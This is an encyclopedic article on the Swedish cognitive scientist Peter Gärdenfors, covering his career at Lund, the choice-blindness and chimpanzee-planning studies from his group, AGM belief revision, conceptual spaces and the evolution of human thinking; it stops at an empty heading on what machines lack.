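# Peter Gärdenfors: his career, his theories of mind and his views on artificial intelligence

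## Education, posts and honours, and the founding of cognitive science at Lund

Peter Gärdenfors (born 1949) is a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist who has spent almost his whole career at Lund University in southern Sweden. He founded cognitive science as a subject there in 1988. The field combines philosophy, psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience and anthropology to study thinking. Specialists know him for a theory of how beliefs should change in response to new information, and for a theory that treats concepts as regions of a space.

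Readers interested in AI are more likely to meet him as a sceptic. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their success has sharpened an argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle all the kinds of cognitive task that humans can. Gärdenfors came to this argument after decades of work on human and animal minds. His short answer to the question whether AI can think, in Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, is no, at least not in the way humans do. His book *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?") came out in Swedish in 2024. Bergström (2025), in a review headed *Kan AI tänka?*, called it well written, and Gärdenfors discussed it in English on Lund University's podcast episode *Can AI think?*

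### From mathematics to a chair

Gärdenfors took his first degree at Lund in 1970, in mathematics, philosophy and computer science, according to the career summary in Academia Europaea's *Peter Gärdenfors*. The combination suited his later work, since both of his best-known theories put a philosophical question into mathematical form. He was a visiting fellow at Princeton in 1973–74 and received his doctorate in theoretical philosophy from Lund in 1974. Theoretical philosophy is the Swedish name for the half of the discipline that includes logic and the theory of knowledge but not ethics. His thesis, "Group Decision Theory", belongs to the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one choice, for instance by voting.

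According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Gärdenfors held various posts in the Lund philosophy department through the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1977 he also spent periods at Umeå, in northern Sweden, filling a vacant associate professorship in the philosophy of science. Lund made him associate professor in 1980. He was at Stanford in 1983–84 and at the Australian National University in Canberra in 1986–87, and he edited the philosophy journal *Theoria* until 1986. In 1985 he published, with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, the paper that introduced what logicians now call the AGM model of belief revision. MIT Press published his book on the same subject, *Knowledge in Flux*, in 1988.

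Gärdenfors also became a professor in 1988, but sources differ on whether his chair was at Lund from the start. His CV lists him as Professor of Cognitive Science at Lund from 1988 to 2016. *Peter Gärdenfors*, from the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study in Uppsala, also dates his full professorship to 1988. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network in information technology, says he held a research chair at the Swedish Council for Research in Humanities and Social Sciences from 1988 to 1994 and only then a chair at Lund. Academia Europaea has published both versions, the two-chair one in its career summary and the Lund-only one on its membership page for him.

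None of these accounts settles the matter. Probably the research council funded a professorship that Gärdenfors held in Lund, and the university took it over in 1994. He founded his Lund research group in 1988, which he would have been unlikely to do if his chair had been elsewhere. If this explanation is right, "professor from 1988" and "Lund chair from 1994" are both correct, and the CV simply omits the source of funding.

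Since 2016 he has been a senior professor, a Swedish title for professors who keep working after retirement. Lund University's staff page, *Peter Gärdenfors*, lists him as professor emeritus.

### Building LUCS

The group is called Lund University Cognitive Science (LUCS). It started early, though it was not among the first. The Cognitive Science Society, the field's association, dates from the mid-1970s. Gärdenfors built up master's and doctoral programmes around the group so that students could train in cognitive science itself, not only in one of the disciplines it draws on.

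LUCS was never large. It was a partner in MindRACES, a research project on artificial systems that anticipate events, and an undated partner page, MindRACES's *LUCS*, gives its size as three postdoctoral researchers and fifteen doctoral students. Researchers at the time were divided between symbolic models, which represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and neural networks, in which simple connected units learn from examples. According to the same page, LUCS's work on machines sought a model of concept formation that would be truer to human psychology than symbolic models and learn faster than neural networks. Its candidate was Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces.

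The group's members and topics ranged well beyond that one programme. *A Smorgasbord of Cognitive Science* (Gärdenfors and Wallin 2008) marked the group's twentieth anniversary with chapters on subjects including the cognitive maps of rats, pigeons, chimpanzees, the drawings people make to get a point across, robots and virtual characters. By then the group had members with backgrounds in psychology, philosophy, computer science, linguistics, computational neuroscience and education. In 2008 Gärdenfors also became principal investigator of Cognition, Communication and Learning, a project funded by a Linnaeus grant, part of a Swedish scheme of long-term support for strong research groups. SCAS describes it as a ten-year project, but Gärdenfors dates it from 2008 to 2020.

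LUCS has continued since its founder retired. It marked its 25th anniversary with two days of lectures in September 2013, and the news list beside Lund University Cognitive Science's *LUCS 25th aniversary* (2014) includes a 2024 appearance by the group's robot, Epi, as an "emotional support karaoke bot" at a gallery weekend in Malmö. The publications in Lund University Cognitive Science's *LUCS in LUCRIS* include a 2025 dissertation on working memory and self-control in archosaurs (the group of animals that includes birds and crocodiles) and a 2026 dissertation on what happens between people and robots when robots fail.

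Gärdenfors lists 25 doctoral students for whom he was main supervisor, from the philosopher Nils-Eric Sahlin in 1984 to Simone Löhndorf in 2021. Several stayed close to the group. Annika Wallin, who finished in 2003, co-edited the anniversary book, and Christian Balkenius, who finished in 1995, was one of two LUCS members in MindRACES. The findings that became best known outside the field came from Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Mathias Osvath, who took their doctorates in 2004, 2006 and 2010. These findings concern how well people know their own reasons and whether an animal can plan ahead.

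### Choice blindness

Hall and Johansson studied whether people notice when they get something other than what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, participants then picked up the photograph and explained their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter had swapped the photographs, so participants were holding the one they had rejected.

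The experimenter swapped the photographs using a conjuring trick. Behind each visible photograph was a hidden one of the other face. The visible cards had black backs and the hidden ones had red backs, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and pushed them forward. The participant then picked up the red-backed card, leaving the black-backed one almost invisible on the black tabletop.

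Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and no more than 26% even when all later reports of suspicion were counted. Johansson and colleagues also varied how long participants could deliberate (two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked) and how similar the two faces were. Participants detected somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time. Similarity made no difference, which is more surprising because some of the pairs looked very little alike. The 26% figure is, if anything, too high, because participants who have caught one swap start looking for others. When the researchers excluded all trials after a participant's first detection, the rate dropped significantly.

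Three raters, who did not know which explanations came from swapped trials, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between participants' explanations of choices they had made and of choices they had not. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually picked wore none.

Johansson and colleagues did not think the participants were simply bored, because the ratings for emotion and detail were near the middle of the scale, not at the bottom. They said the experiment did not reveal the mechanism. A more obvious worry is that it matters little which of two strangers is prettier, and people may keep better track of choices that matter to them. Later experiments by Hall and Johansson show that low stakes can't fully explain the result. Shoppers who tasted two jams or teas, and then got the wrong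 one back as their favourite, noticed about a third of the time. In a study of a Swedish general election, published in 2013, the researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a survey on political issues, and 92% of the participants accepted and endorsed the altered answers.

The 2005 paper came out of LUCS, and Johansson included it in his thesis, *Choice Blindness*, which he defended at Lund in 2006. Gärdenfors did not co-write the paper, but its authors thank him for comments.

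### The chimpanzee that stored stones

Osvath studied Santino, the dominant male in a small group of chimpanzees at Furuvik Zoo, near Gävle, Sweden. In *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (2009), Osvath argued that Santino prepared in the morning for attacks on visitors later in the day.

For several days in 1997, visitors to the zoo faced unusually heavy stone-throwing. The chimpanzees live on a moated island, which had few loose stones. Staff who went over to clean found five caches of stones on the shore facing the public. Each held three to five stones, and algae on them suggested they came from the moat, according to Scientific American's *Planning of the Apes*. A keeper then hid and watched. According to a passage of Osvath's paper quoted in The Local, Santino took stones from the water before opening time on five consecutive days, cached them and later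 threw them. From 1998 he also broke pieces off the island's concrete and stored those.

Osvath argued that Santino planned his throwing because he gathered stones hours ahead, with no visitor in sight, and was calm while gathering but agitated when throwing. Present anger therefore can't explain the gathering. The weak point was that nobody had seen him make the first caches. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, grant that the habit could have begun by chance and that Santino could have discovered only later how the piles were useful. They reply that a chance start would not explain the hours of delay or why he made missiles from concrete.

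Their own observations, from the 2010 season, are harder to put down to habit. Three times in a row Santino worked himself into a display with concrete in hand, and three times the guide moved the visitors back before he could throw. When the group returned, 190 minutes later, he strolled towards them with two pieces of concrete, stopped to fish an apple out of the water, took a bite, and threw without warning once he was in range. The next day, after two more failed displays, he carried a heap of hay out from the indoor enclosure and set it down near the visitors' area, with a missile under it. Hiding missiles close to the crowd became his preferred method. (The zoo had castrated him in the hope of calming him down, and in 2009 Osvath thought the throwing might be over.)

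The hay is important because Santino had no earlier success with hidden missiles to repeat. Osvath and Karvonen infer that he could picture how absent visitors would behave and arrange things accordingly. Their inference does not require that he understood what visitors could see or believe. The study covers only one animal, who did anything with projectiles on just two of the 114 days he was monitored during the main season. It is good evidence that a chimpanzee can plan in this way, but it gives little indication of how many do. Gärdenfors himself studied what animals can foresee as part of his work on how human thinking evolved.

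### Posts abroad

Gärdenfors has held about twenty visiting posts. He held the early ones, at Princeton, Stanford and Canberra, when he worked as a logician and philosopher of science. The later ones followed his move towards studying the origins of language and thought.

He spent the academic year 2015–16 at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute that gives scholars a year free for research. His project there, described in the institute's *Peter Gärdenfors*, was to explain why languages have nouns, verbs and adjectives in terms of what early humans needed to tell each other when they planned together or made agreements. He thought theories of how language evolved concentrated too much on grammar, and proposed to begin with meaning instead.

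Gärdenfors had six stays at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study in South Africa between 2013 and 2021, and has been a senior research associate at the Palaeo-Research Institute of the University of Johannesburg since 2019. He needed to work with archaeologists because his later work treats spears, bows and poisoned arrows as evidence of how their makers reasoned. For instance, he wrote a 2018 paper on early hunting technologies with Marlize Lombard. He was also an adjunct professor at the University of Technology Sydney from 2013 to 2019.

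### Academies and prizes

Gärdenfors was elected to the Royal Swedish Academy of Letters, History and Antiquities in 1996, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in 2009 and the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2018. Few philosophers belong to all three. He also joined Academia Europaea in 1999 and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, in 2004. He became a fellow of the Cognitive Science Society in 2016 and of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association in 2024.

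From 2011 to 2017 he served on the committee that assesses candidates for the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel on behalf of the Academy of Sciences. His 1974 thesis helps explain the appointment, because it was on decision theory, which belongs to economics about as much as to philosophy.

His first prize was the Rausing Prize in the humanities, in 1996. In 2021 the Academy of Letters awarded him the Swenson Prize, worth 700,000 kronor, citing his groundbreaking and original contribution to research in the humanities, above all in developing cognitive science (Kungl. Vitterhetsakademien, 2021). In 2025 he won the Jean Nicod Prize, the award that counts for most among philosophers of mind. It comes with a lecture series in Paris, and the École normale supérieure's announcement, *Peter Gärdenfors* (2025), lists four lectures that May under the title "The Evolution of Cognition".

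By his own count, Gärdenfors has written more than 400 articles and been cited about 31,000 times, and he calls himself the most cited humanities scholar in Sweden. People who write for several disciplines tend to be cited more, and few humanities scholars have published in computer science or biology as he has. He also reports an Erdős number of 3 and a Bacon number of 3, meaning that he is three steps from the mathematician Paul Erdős through co-authored papers and three from the actor Kevin Bacon through shared films.

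### A public figure

Many people outside the university in Sweden know of Gärdenfors. *Hur Homo blev sapiens* (2000), on the evolution of thinking, has appeared in six other languages, including English (Oxford University Press). *Lusten att förstå* ("The desire to understand", 2010) is about how people learn and, by his account, has been widely read by teachers and teacher trainers. From 2016 to 2019 he sat on the Academy of Sciences' committee on the future of schools.

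From 2007 to 2020, Gärdenfors was vice chairman of Natur och Kultur, a foundation that also publishes books, including *Lusten att förstå*. In 2025 he won its prize for the best debate book, the Swedish term for a book that argues a case on a public question. His CV lists the prize but does not name the winning book.

He appears regularly on Swedish radio and television, including the philosophy programme *Filosofiska rummet*. Since the arrival of ChatGPT, he has often talked about AI. In 2023 he discussed human and artificial thinking with Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, at the Gothenburg science festival, in a session recorded in Lund University's *Peter Gärdenfors på Vetenskaps-festivalen i Göteborg om mänskligt och artificiellt tänkande* (2023). He also continues to speak on other subjects. According to the department's news lists, he discussed animals that laugh in November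 2025 and imagination, on the programme *I hjärnan på Louise Epstein*, in June 2026.

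## His theories of how beliefs change and what concepts are

In his early work, Gärdenfors asked how people should decide when they know very little. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account, represents a person's knowledge by a single set of probabilities. The person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two decisions with the same probabilities and stakes should therefore come out the same way.

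In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, a 1982 paper reprinted in 1988, Gärdenfors and his doctoral student Nils-Eric Sahlin argued that this is a mistake. They imagine a Miss Julie, who can bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in match A and thinks them evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in match B. She has heard that one player in match C is far better than the other, but not which. If pressed, she would give each player a probability of one half in all three matches. Yet she could reasonably bet on match A and not on the others.

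Gärdenfors and Sahlin's remedy is for Julie to consider every probability that her evidence leaves as a serious possibility, and to judge each option by its worst expected result. Suppose a bet wins her 120 kronor or loses her 100. If the probability of winning is one half, she can expect to gain 10 kronor on average. For match A, she might take seriously only probabilities between 0.48 and 0.52, and even at 0.48 the bet has an expected gain of 5.60. For match B, she might have to allow for a probability as low as 0.1, where the expected result is a loss of 78, so she should decline. The rule is very cautious, since someone who knows little and follows it will turn down many bets that would have paid. But it distinguishes between knowing that the odds are even and having no idea what they are.

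### The AGM model

In the AGM model, a person either accepts a sentence or does not, without degrees of probability. The model is about how she should change her beliefs when she learns something that contradicts them. Gärdenfors came to this problem through conditional sentences ("if p, then q"), while Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes. Repealing a law is similar to giving up a belief, because the remaining laws may still imply the repealed one. According to the abstract of their joint 1985 paper on PhilArchive, Gärdenfors had worked out general postulates for such changes, and Alchourrón and Makinson had studied one way of carrying them out.

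The model represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains every logical consequence of its own members. No real person is that good at logic. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as everything a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has noticed. K can change in three ways:

- Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing.
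- Contraction (K ÷ p) removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision (K ∗ p) adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the beliefs consistent.

Expansion is easy to define, but logic does not determine a unique result for contraction or revision. The AGM postulates therefore set limits on what counts as a rational change. After a revision, the person must believe the new information, and her beliefs must be consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. If it conflicts with nothing she already believed, she just adds it. Logically equivalent sentences must lead to the same revision. Two further postulates require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q does not conflict with the result of the revision by p. The postulates are based on the idea that information takes effort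 to acquire, so people should not discard it needlessly.

Revision reduces to the other two operations through the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words: to accept p, first give up the belief that p is false, then add p.

Gärdenfors (1992) illustrates the difficulty with an example in *Belief Revision*. Someone believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. She therefore believes that the bird is white. Then she sees that it is black. Under the Levi identity, she must first give up "the bird is white", which means dropping at least one of the four beliefs that imply it. Logically, she could drop any of them.

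If she keeps as much as she can, by picking one of the many largest possible subsets of her beliefs that do not imply that the bird is white, she keeps far too much. Alchourrón and Makinson had proved that after the revision she would have an opinion on every question her language can express. If she keeps only what all these subsets have in common, she keeps far too little. On seeing a black bird, she would forget everything except that the bird is black and what follows from it. In their 1985 paper, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed partial meet contraction, which selects the best of the subsets and keeps what those have in common. They proved that the operations of this kind are exactly the ones that satisfy the six basic postulates for contraction.

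Gärdenfors used epistemic entrenchment, which he developed in *Knowledge in Flux* and in a 1988 paper with Makinson, to explain what makes one subset of beliefs better than another. Beliefs that are more useful for explaining things and making plans are more entrenched, and a person should give up the least entrenched ones first. Laws of nature, for instance, should usually outrank single facts. The ordering needs no numbers, but it has to respect logic. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because anyone who gives up q has to give up p as well. "p and q" is only as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two.

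Suppose the woman with the swan has only a dealer's word that it comes from Sweden. This is the weakest of her four beliefs, and her belief that the bird is white is no firmer. She then gives up the belief that it comes from Sweden, keeps the other three, and concludes that the black swan comes from outside Europe. If she had trapped the bird herself beside a Swedish lake, the generalisation about European swans would probably be her weakest belief, and she would have to give it up. She would still need to decide whether to keep a weaker version, such as "all European swans except this one are white".

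Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every ordering of this kind determines exactly one contraction that satisfies all the postulates, and that every such contraction comes from an ordering. The contraction follows mechanically from the ordering, but the AGM model takes the ordering as given, and a critic could fairly say that producing it requires most of the hard thinking.

AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Sven Ove Hansson, who revised the entry in July 2026, is one of the model's main critics.

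### The trouble with recovery

The most disputed AGM postulate is recovery, which concerns contraction. Under this postulate, someone who gives up a belief and then adds it back should regain everything she lost. This often seems right. A man who can't find his key in his usual pocket stops believing that he has it, and when he finds it half a second later, he regains the beliefs he gave up.

Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, discuss a case where recovery seems wrong. A reader believes that Cleopatra had a son, and therefore that she had a child. In the encyclopedia's version, the reader learns that her source was a historical novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she must now believe in the son again, though she has no good evidence for one. This happens because contraction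 removes so little that it leaves behind the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from the old belief in a son and does not by itself imply that there was a child. Combined with the reader's new belief in a child, that sentence implies that Cleopatra had a son.

Makinson replied that such cases tacitly assume the reader believed one thing only because of another, which the model leaves out. He argued that recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, in which beliefs carry no record of their reasons. Hansson answered that human beliefs always come with reasons, so if naked theories offer no counterexamples to recovery, they offer no examples in its favour either. Hansson seems right if the aim is to model people.

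Glaister (2000), in *Recovery Recovered*, defends the postulate differently, arguing that the critics have misidentified what the reader gives up. When the reader discovers that the book is a novel, she should drop both the belief that Cleopatra had a child and the belief that "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", since the book was her only ground for both. Recovery then does no harm. This answers the Cleopatra example, but someone has to work out, case by case, what a person has really stopped believing before the model can be of any use.

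The dispute over recovery hardly affects AGM's account of revision. Gärdenfors pointed out in 1992 that the Levi identity can produce a well-behaved revision even if the contraction does not satisfy recovery. Recovery preserves sentences of the form "if the bird is white, then such-and-such". Revision then adds that the bird is not white, which implies every sentence of that form anyway.

### From beliefs to concepts

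The AGM model treats "all European swans are white" as a unit. It does not explain what "white" means or why the word is suitable for generalising about swans. Gärdenfors told the BJKS Podcast that he came to study concepts through the second question. That question is part of the problem of induction, the problem of what justifies generalising from observed cases to all cases.

Nelson Goodman had used an invented word, "grue", to show how awkward the problem is. In Gärdenfors's version, something is grue if it is green before 2025 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before 2025 was therefore both green and grue, yet nobody expected emeralds to turn blue. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer "green", so Gärdenfors looked for one in geometry.

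He set out the theory in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). It describes things by quality dimensions, the respects in which they can be more or less alike. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) gives temperature, weight, brightness and pitch as examples. An object is a point with a position on each dimension, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, and colour needs three dimensions. Kinship and biological species have no continuous scale, but one can measure the distance between two species by counting the steps between them on a family tree. By that measure, rats are closer to whales than fish are.

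Some dimensions are probably innate, since an animal that could not tell near from far would be unlikely to survive. Children learn others, such as volume, which they confuse with the height of the liquid in a glass until about the age of five. Scientists add more, as when Newton separated mass from weight. Gärdenfors thinks that most scientific revolutions are changes of this sort and do not differ in principle from a child's discovery of volume.

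Concepts are regions of the space, and natural concepts are convex regions, which means that if two points belong to one, so does every point between them. If two shades both count as red, so does any shade in between. "Grue" fails this test on a chart of hue against time. A green object in 2020 and a blue object in 2050 are both grue, but the point halfway between them, a blue-green object in 2035, is not. If the chart were redrawn with grue as a basic quality, "green" would fail the test instead. The test therefore rules out grue only if there are independent reasons to prefer some dimensions, which is why it matters to Gärdenfors that many dimensions come from the senses.

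The theory also fits the psychological finding that people classify things more by comparing them with a typical example, or prototype, than by applying a definition. In a space with just two dimensions, width and height, the prototype of a cup might be at (2,2) and that of a bowl at (8,2). An object four units wide and five tall, at (4,5), is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, units from the cup and √(4² + 3²), or 5, units from the bowl, so it counts as a cup. By the same rule, anything less than five units wide is a cup, and anything wider is a bowl. Both regions are convex, and this holds for any number of prototypes as long as distance means ordinary straight-line distance.

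This would explain how children can learn a word from a few examples. A couple of cups and a couple of bowls are enough to place two prototypes roughly, and the prototypes divide the whole space, including objects the child has never seen.

Speed of learning is also one reason Gärdenfors places conceptual spaces between symbols and neural networks. He had trained in logic and written AI programs in Lisp, a symbol-processing language, and he found that symbolic systems handled similarity badly and needed someone to define their terms in advance. Neural networks could pick up patterns without definitions, but they needed thousands of examples, and nobody could tell exactly what they had learned. He did not want to replace either. A network can learn to produce the regions of a conceptual space, and words can label them, so he regards the three as descriptions of the same mind at different levels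 of detail. His complaint about examples is partly out of date, since a modern language model can pick up a new word from one or two uses, but only after training on far more words than any child hears.

In *Geometry of Meaning* (2014), Gärdenfors extended the theory to different kinds of words. Adjectives such as "red" or "heavy" usually pick out a region in one domain, while nouns such as "apple" combine several domains, including colour, shape and taste. Verbs stand for changes or forces, which he represents as arrows in the space. In 2018, he and the neuroscientists Jacob Bellmund, Edvard Moser and Christian Doeller proposed in *Science* that the brain cells that help animals navigate physical space may also map spaces of concepts. Gärdenfors says that Bellmund did most of the work.

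### Is convexity a law?

Convexity is the most criticized claim in the theory. In a 2017 paper, *A Case Against Convexity in Conceptual Spaces*, the philosopher José Hernández-Conde argued that every argument for it rests on a doubtful assumption. One is that distance from each prototype counts equally. Suppose instead that bowls are a stricter category, so that distance from the bowl prototype counts double. Objects at (4,2) and (16,2) are then cups, but the object midway between them, at (10,2), is a bowl. The cup region now has a hole in it, so it is not convex. Other ways of measuring distance can also produce regions that are not convex.

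Gärdenfors replied in 2019, in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*. He treats convexity as a claim about the concepts people actually have, which evidence could refute, and does not claim to derive it from the mathematics. This is a reasonable answer to the cups and bowls example. The double weighting is mathematically fine, but under it, people would call something sixteen units wide and two units tall a cup, and whether any human category works like that is an empirical question.

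The best evidence comes from colour words. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) cites work by Gerhard Jäger, who analysed data from the World Color Survey, a large dataset on how speakers of different languages name colours, and found support for the claim that colour words pick out convex regions. It also describes an experiment in which neural networks learned artificial colour vocabularies more easily when they were more convex. That would help explain why languages favour convex words. But the experiment treats convexity as a matter of degree, which suggests a strong tendency that allows exceptions.

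Outside colour, the claim is harder to test, partly because Gärdenfors has some freedom in deciding what "between" means. For example, if one person stands north of a house and another stands south of it, both are outside the house, but the point midway between them is inside. Gärdenfors and the linguist Joost Zwarts dealt with prepositions by measuring position as a direction and a distance from a landmark, so that the path from north to south runs around the house. This is a reasonable way to describe places, but a theorist who can choose a new measure for each difficult word will rarely meet a counterexample. The word "natural" is also ambiguous. On the podcast, Gärdenfors suggested that convexity could define what a natural concept is, but he also described natural concepts as the ones that people have words for. Only the second description makes the claim testable, because the first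 makes it true by definition. On the second reading, convexity is well supported for colour and a promising hypothesis for other words.

### Reasoning with concepts

Gärdenfors returns to reasoning in his latest book, *Reasoning with Concepts* (Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez, 2026), which brings together several kinds of inference that psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied separately. His co-author, Matías Osta-Vélez, is a philosopher of science at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, and the book follows an article the two published in 2023. In the abstract of a talk in February 2026, Gärdenfors called the book's subject "informal logic".

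One such inference extends a property from one category to another. Most people who are told that robins have a certain enzyme will more readily expect it in sparrows than in ostriches. Neither conclusion follows logically, but sparrows are closer to robins in the space of birds. Another kind involves generics, which are sentences such as "birds fly" that people accept even though they know about penguins. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez analyse both kinds, along with analogies, using distances and prototypes.

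Their work on expectations also helps with the problem that the AGM model left open. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird expects Tweety to fly, and withdraws the expectation on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In the 1990s, Gärdenfors and Makinson modelled this with an ordering of expectations much like the entrenchment ordering, and again took the ordering as given. In a 2022 article, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors proposed to construct it from conceptual spaces. A typical bird flies, so the expectation is strong for birds near the prototype and weaker for penguins, which are far from it. Geometry gives a reason for ranking expectations about kinds of things this way, but it can't supply every ordering that belief revision needs. How much one trusts a dealer's word about a swan, for example, has little to do with similarity.

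Gärdenfors says the models explain much of what psychologists have found in experiments on these kinds of reasoning. The publisher also promises new predictions, which will be the better test because such a flexible framework can be made to fit many results after the fact.

### Finding conceptual spaces in AI models

The theory has long been hard to apply in AI because someone has to build the conceptual space. Researchers usually did this by asking people to judge how similar things are, which takes too long for thousands of objects. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, tried to extract the dimensions from language models instead.

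A language model can turn any phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the phrase in a space with thousands of dimensions. None of these dimensions corresponds neatly to sweetness, so Kumar and colleagues embedded the description of a prototype, "a very sweet food", and scored each food by how well its embedding lined up with that one. At first this barely worked, because the model put general descriptions in a different part of the space from the names of particular foods. They then trained the model further on 123 properties, each with seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon for "long river". They also trained it to rank things on scales such as the roughness of rocks and the intensity of smells, but left the taste data out of this training so they could use it for the test.

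The test used human ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami, and the method had to pick which of two foods rated higher. With Llama 3, a fairly small model from Meta, accuracy rose from 53.5%, little better than chance, to about 73%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 123 properties. Accuracy was highest for saltiness (79%) and sweetness (78%) and lowest for bitterness (61%). The method did slightly better than asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, to compare the foods directly, though GPT-4.1 did much better on matters of fact such as size and height.

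The method also gives each food a position on the scale, which pairwise comparisons do not. For sweetness, the positions correlated at 0.75 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model rated coffee with sugar far sweeter than people did, and cola less sweet.

These results show that a language model contains usable information about how things taste, and that a prototype is a good way to extract it. They are weaker evidence for Gärdenfors's theory of concepts, because Kumar and colleagues chose the dimensions themselves and did not test whether distances in the space match people's judgements of similarity, or whether its concepts are convex. Their prototypes, such as "a very sweet food", also mark the far end of a scale, whereas Gärdenfors's sit at the centre of a region.

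The same difference appears in research on image models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of how the vision model DINO represents images, proposes that the model's concepts form convex regions and cites Gärdenfors in support, but it places the prototypes at extreme points of those regions. If such models work this way, their concepts are close to his convex concepts, except in where the typical examples lie.

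## His research on how thinking evolved, and his case that AI does not think as humans do

Gärdenfors judges machines by a standard he developed in his work on humans and other animals. In *How Homo Became Sapiens*, first published in 2000, he argued that human thinking differs from that of other animals mainly in its detachment. Many animals can think of something absent when a cue reminds them of it, as when a scent reminds a dog of food. Humans can also do this without a cue, for example when they think about what they will eat next winter, and they can imagine an action before taking it. The chimpanzee Santino stored stones for visitors who had not yet arrived, which suggests that the difference is one of degree.

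Gärdenfors has since divided the question into parts. In May 2025 he brought several of them together in his Jean Nicod lectures in Paris, which covered causes, other minds, teaching and language.

### Tracks, tools and teachers

Causal cognition is the ability to reason about causes and effects. Humans share its simplest forms, in which the cause is a bodily movement, with other animals. But according to the École normale supérieure's abstracts of the lectures, other animals almost never reason from an effect back to its cause. A hunter does this whenever she finds antelope hoofprints. She infers that the animal passed by, then works out from the depth and spacing of the prints how heavy it was and whether it was running. To guess where it went, she also has to think about what it wants.

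In a 2017 paper centred on tracking, Marlize Lombard and Gärdenfors sorted causal thinking into seven grades. The lowest is knowing the effects of one's own actions. Higher grades include reading the minds of one's own species, then those of other species, and understanding non-living causes. The highest is combining causes into networks and applying what one has learned in one area to another.

Their 2018 paper applied the idea to weapons that require reasoning about causes further and further from the user's own body. Someone who throws a spear feels the force in her arm. An archer stores force in bent wood, and a hunter with poisoned arrows relies on poison, which nobody can feel and which works only after a delay.

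But tools are only indirect evidence of how their makers thought. Derex and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, had people adjust weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person passed their results on to the next. The wheels got faster, but the later participants understood them no better than the first ones had. Gärdenfors, Anders Högberg and Lombard wrote a comment on the study that year, listed in Lund University's *Bibliography*, and Gärdenfors discussed the wheel experiment again in a critical article in 2024. A wheel with a few movable weights is much easier to improve by trial and error than a poisoned arrow, which does nothing until someone has found a poison that works. Still, generations of hunters could have discovered a good deal by chance, so a clever weapon is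 weak evidence of what any one maker understood.

Gärdenfors also divides intersubjectivity, the ability to grasp what goes on in others' minds, into five domains: emotion, desire, attention, intention and belief. An animal can be good at one and poor at another. Lund University's article on his book describes an experiment in which rats stopped pressing a lever that gave them food when it also gave another rat a shock. This suggests that rats respond to another rat's emotions, but not that they know what it believes. Children usually begin to pass tests about other people's false beliefs at around four.

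Some kinds of cooperation need several of these abilities at once. People planning a hunt for next week have to share intentions about something not in front of them. People also help strangers who have a reputation for helping others, and reputations spread only if people can communicate about someone absent.

Gärdenfors and Högberg, an archaeologist, made a similar analysis of teaching. It has six forms, in roughly the order in which Gärdenfors thinks they evolved:

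- giving approval or disapproval
- drawing attention to something
- demonstrating or miming an action
- communicating a concept
- explaining how concepts are related
- telling a story

Only the first two occur in other animals. Gärdenfors thinks our ancestors needed demonstration to teach each other how to make Oldowan tools, the earliest widespread stone tools, and needed to communicate concepts to teach how to make the later Acheulean hand axes. Neither required symbolic language, so he argues, contrary to the usual account, that teaching could come before language and helped to bring it about. A teacher who mimes striking a stone can refer to a stone that is not there. Over time, he argues, groups turned such mimes into conventional signs, which became a first language of gestures and sounds.

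### What he thinks machines lack

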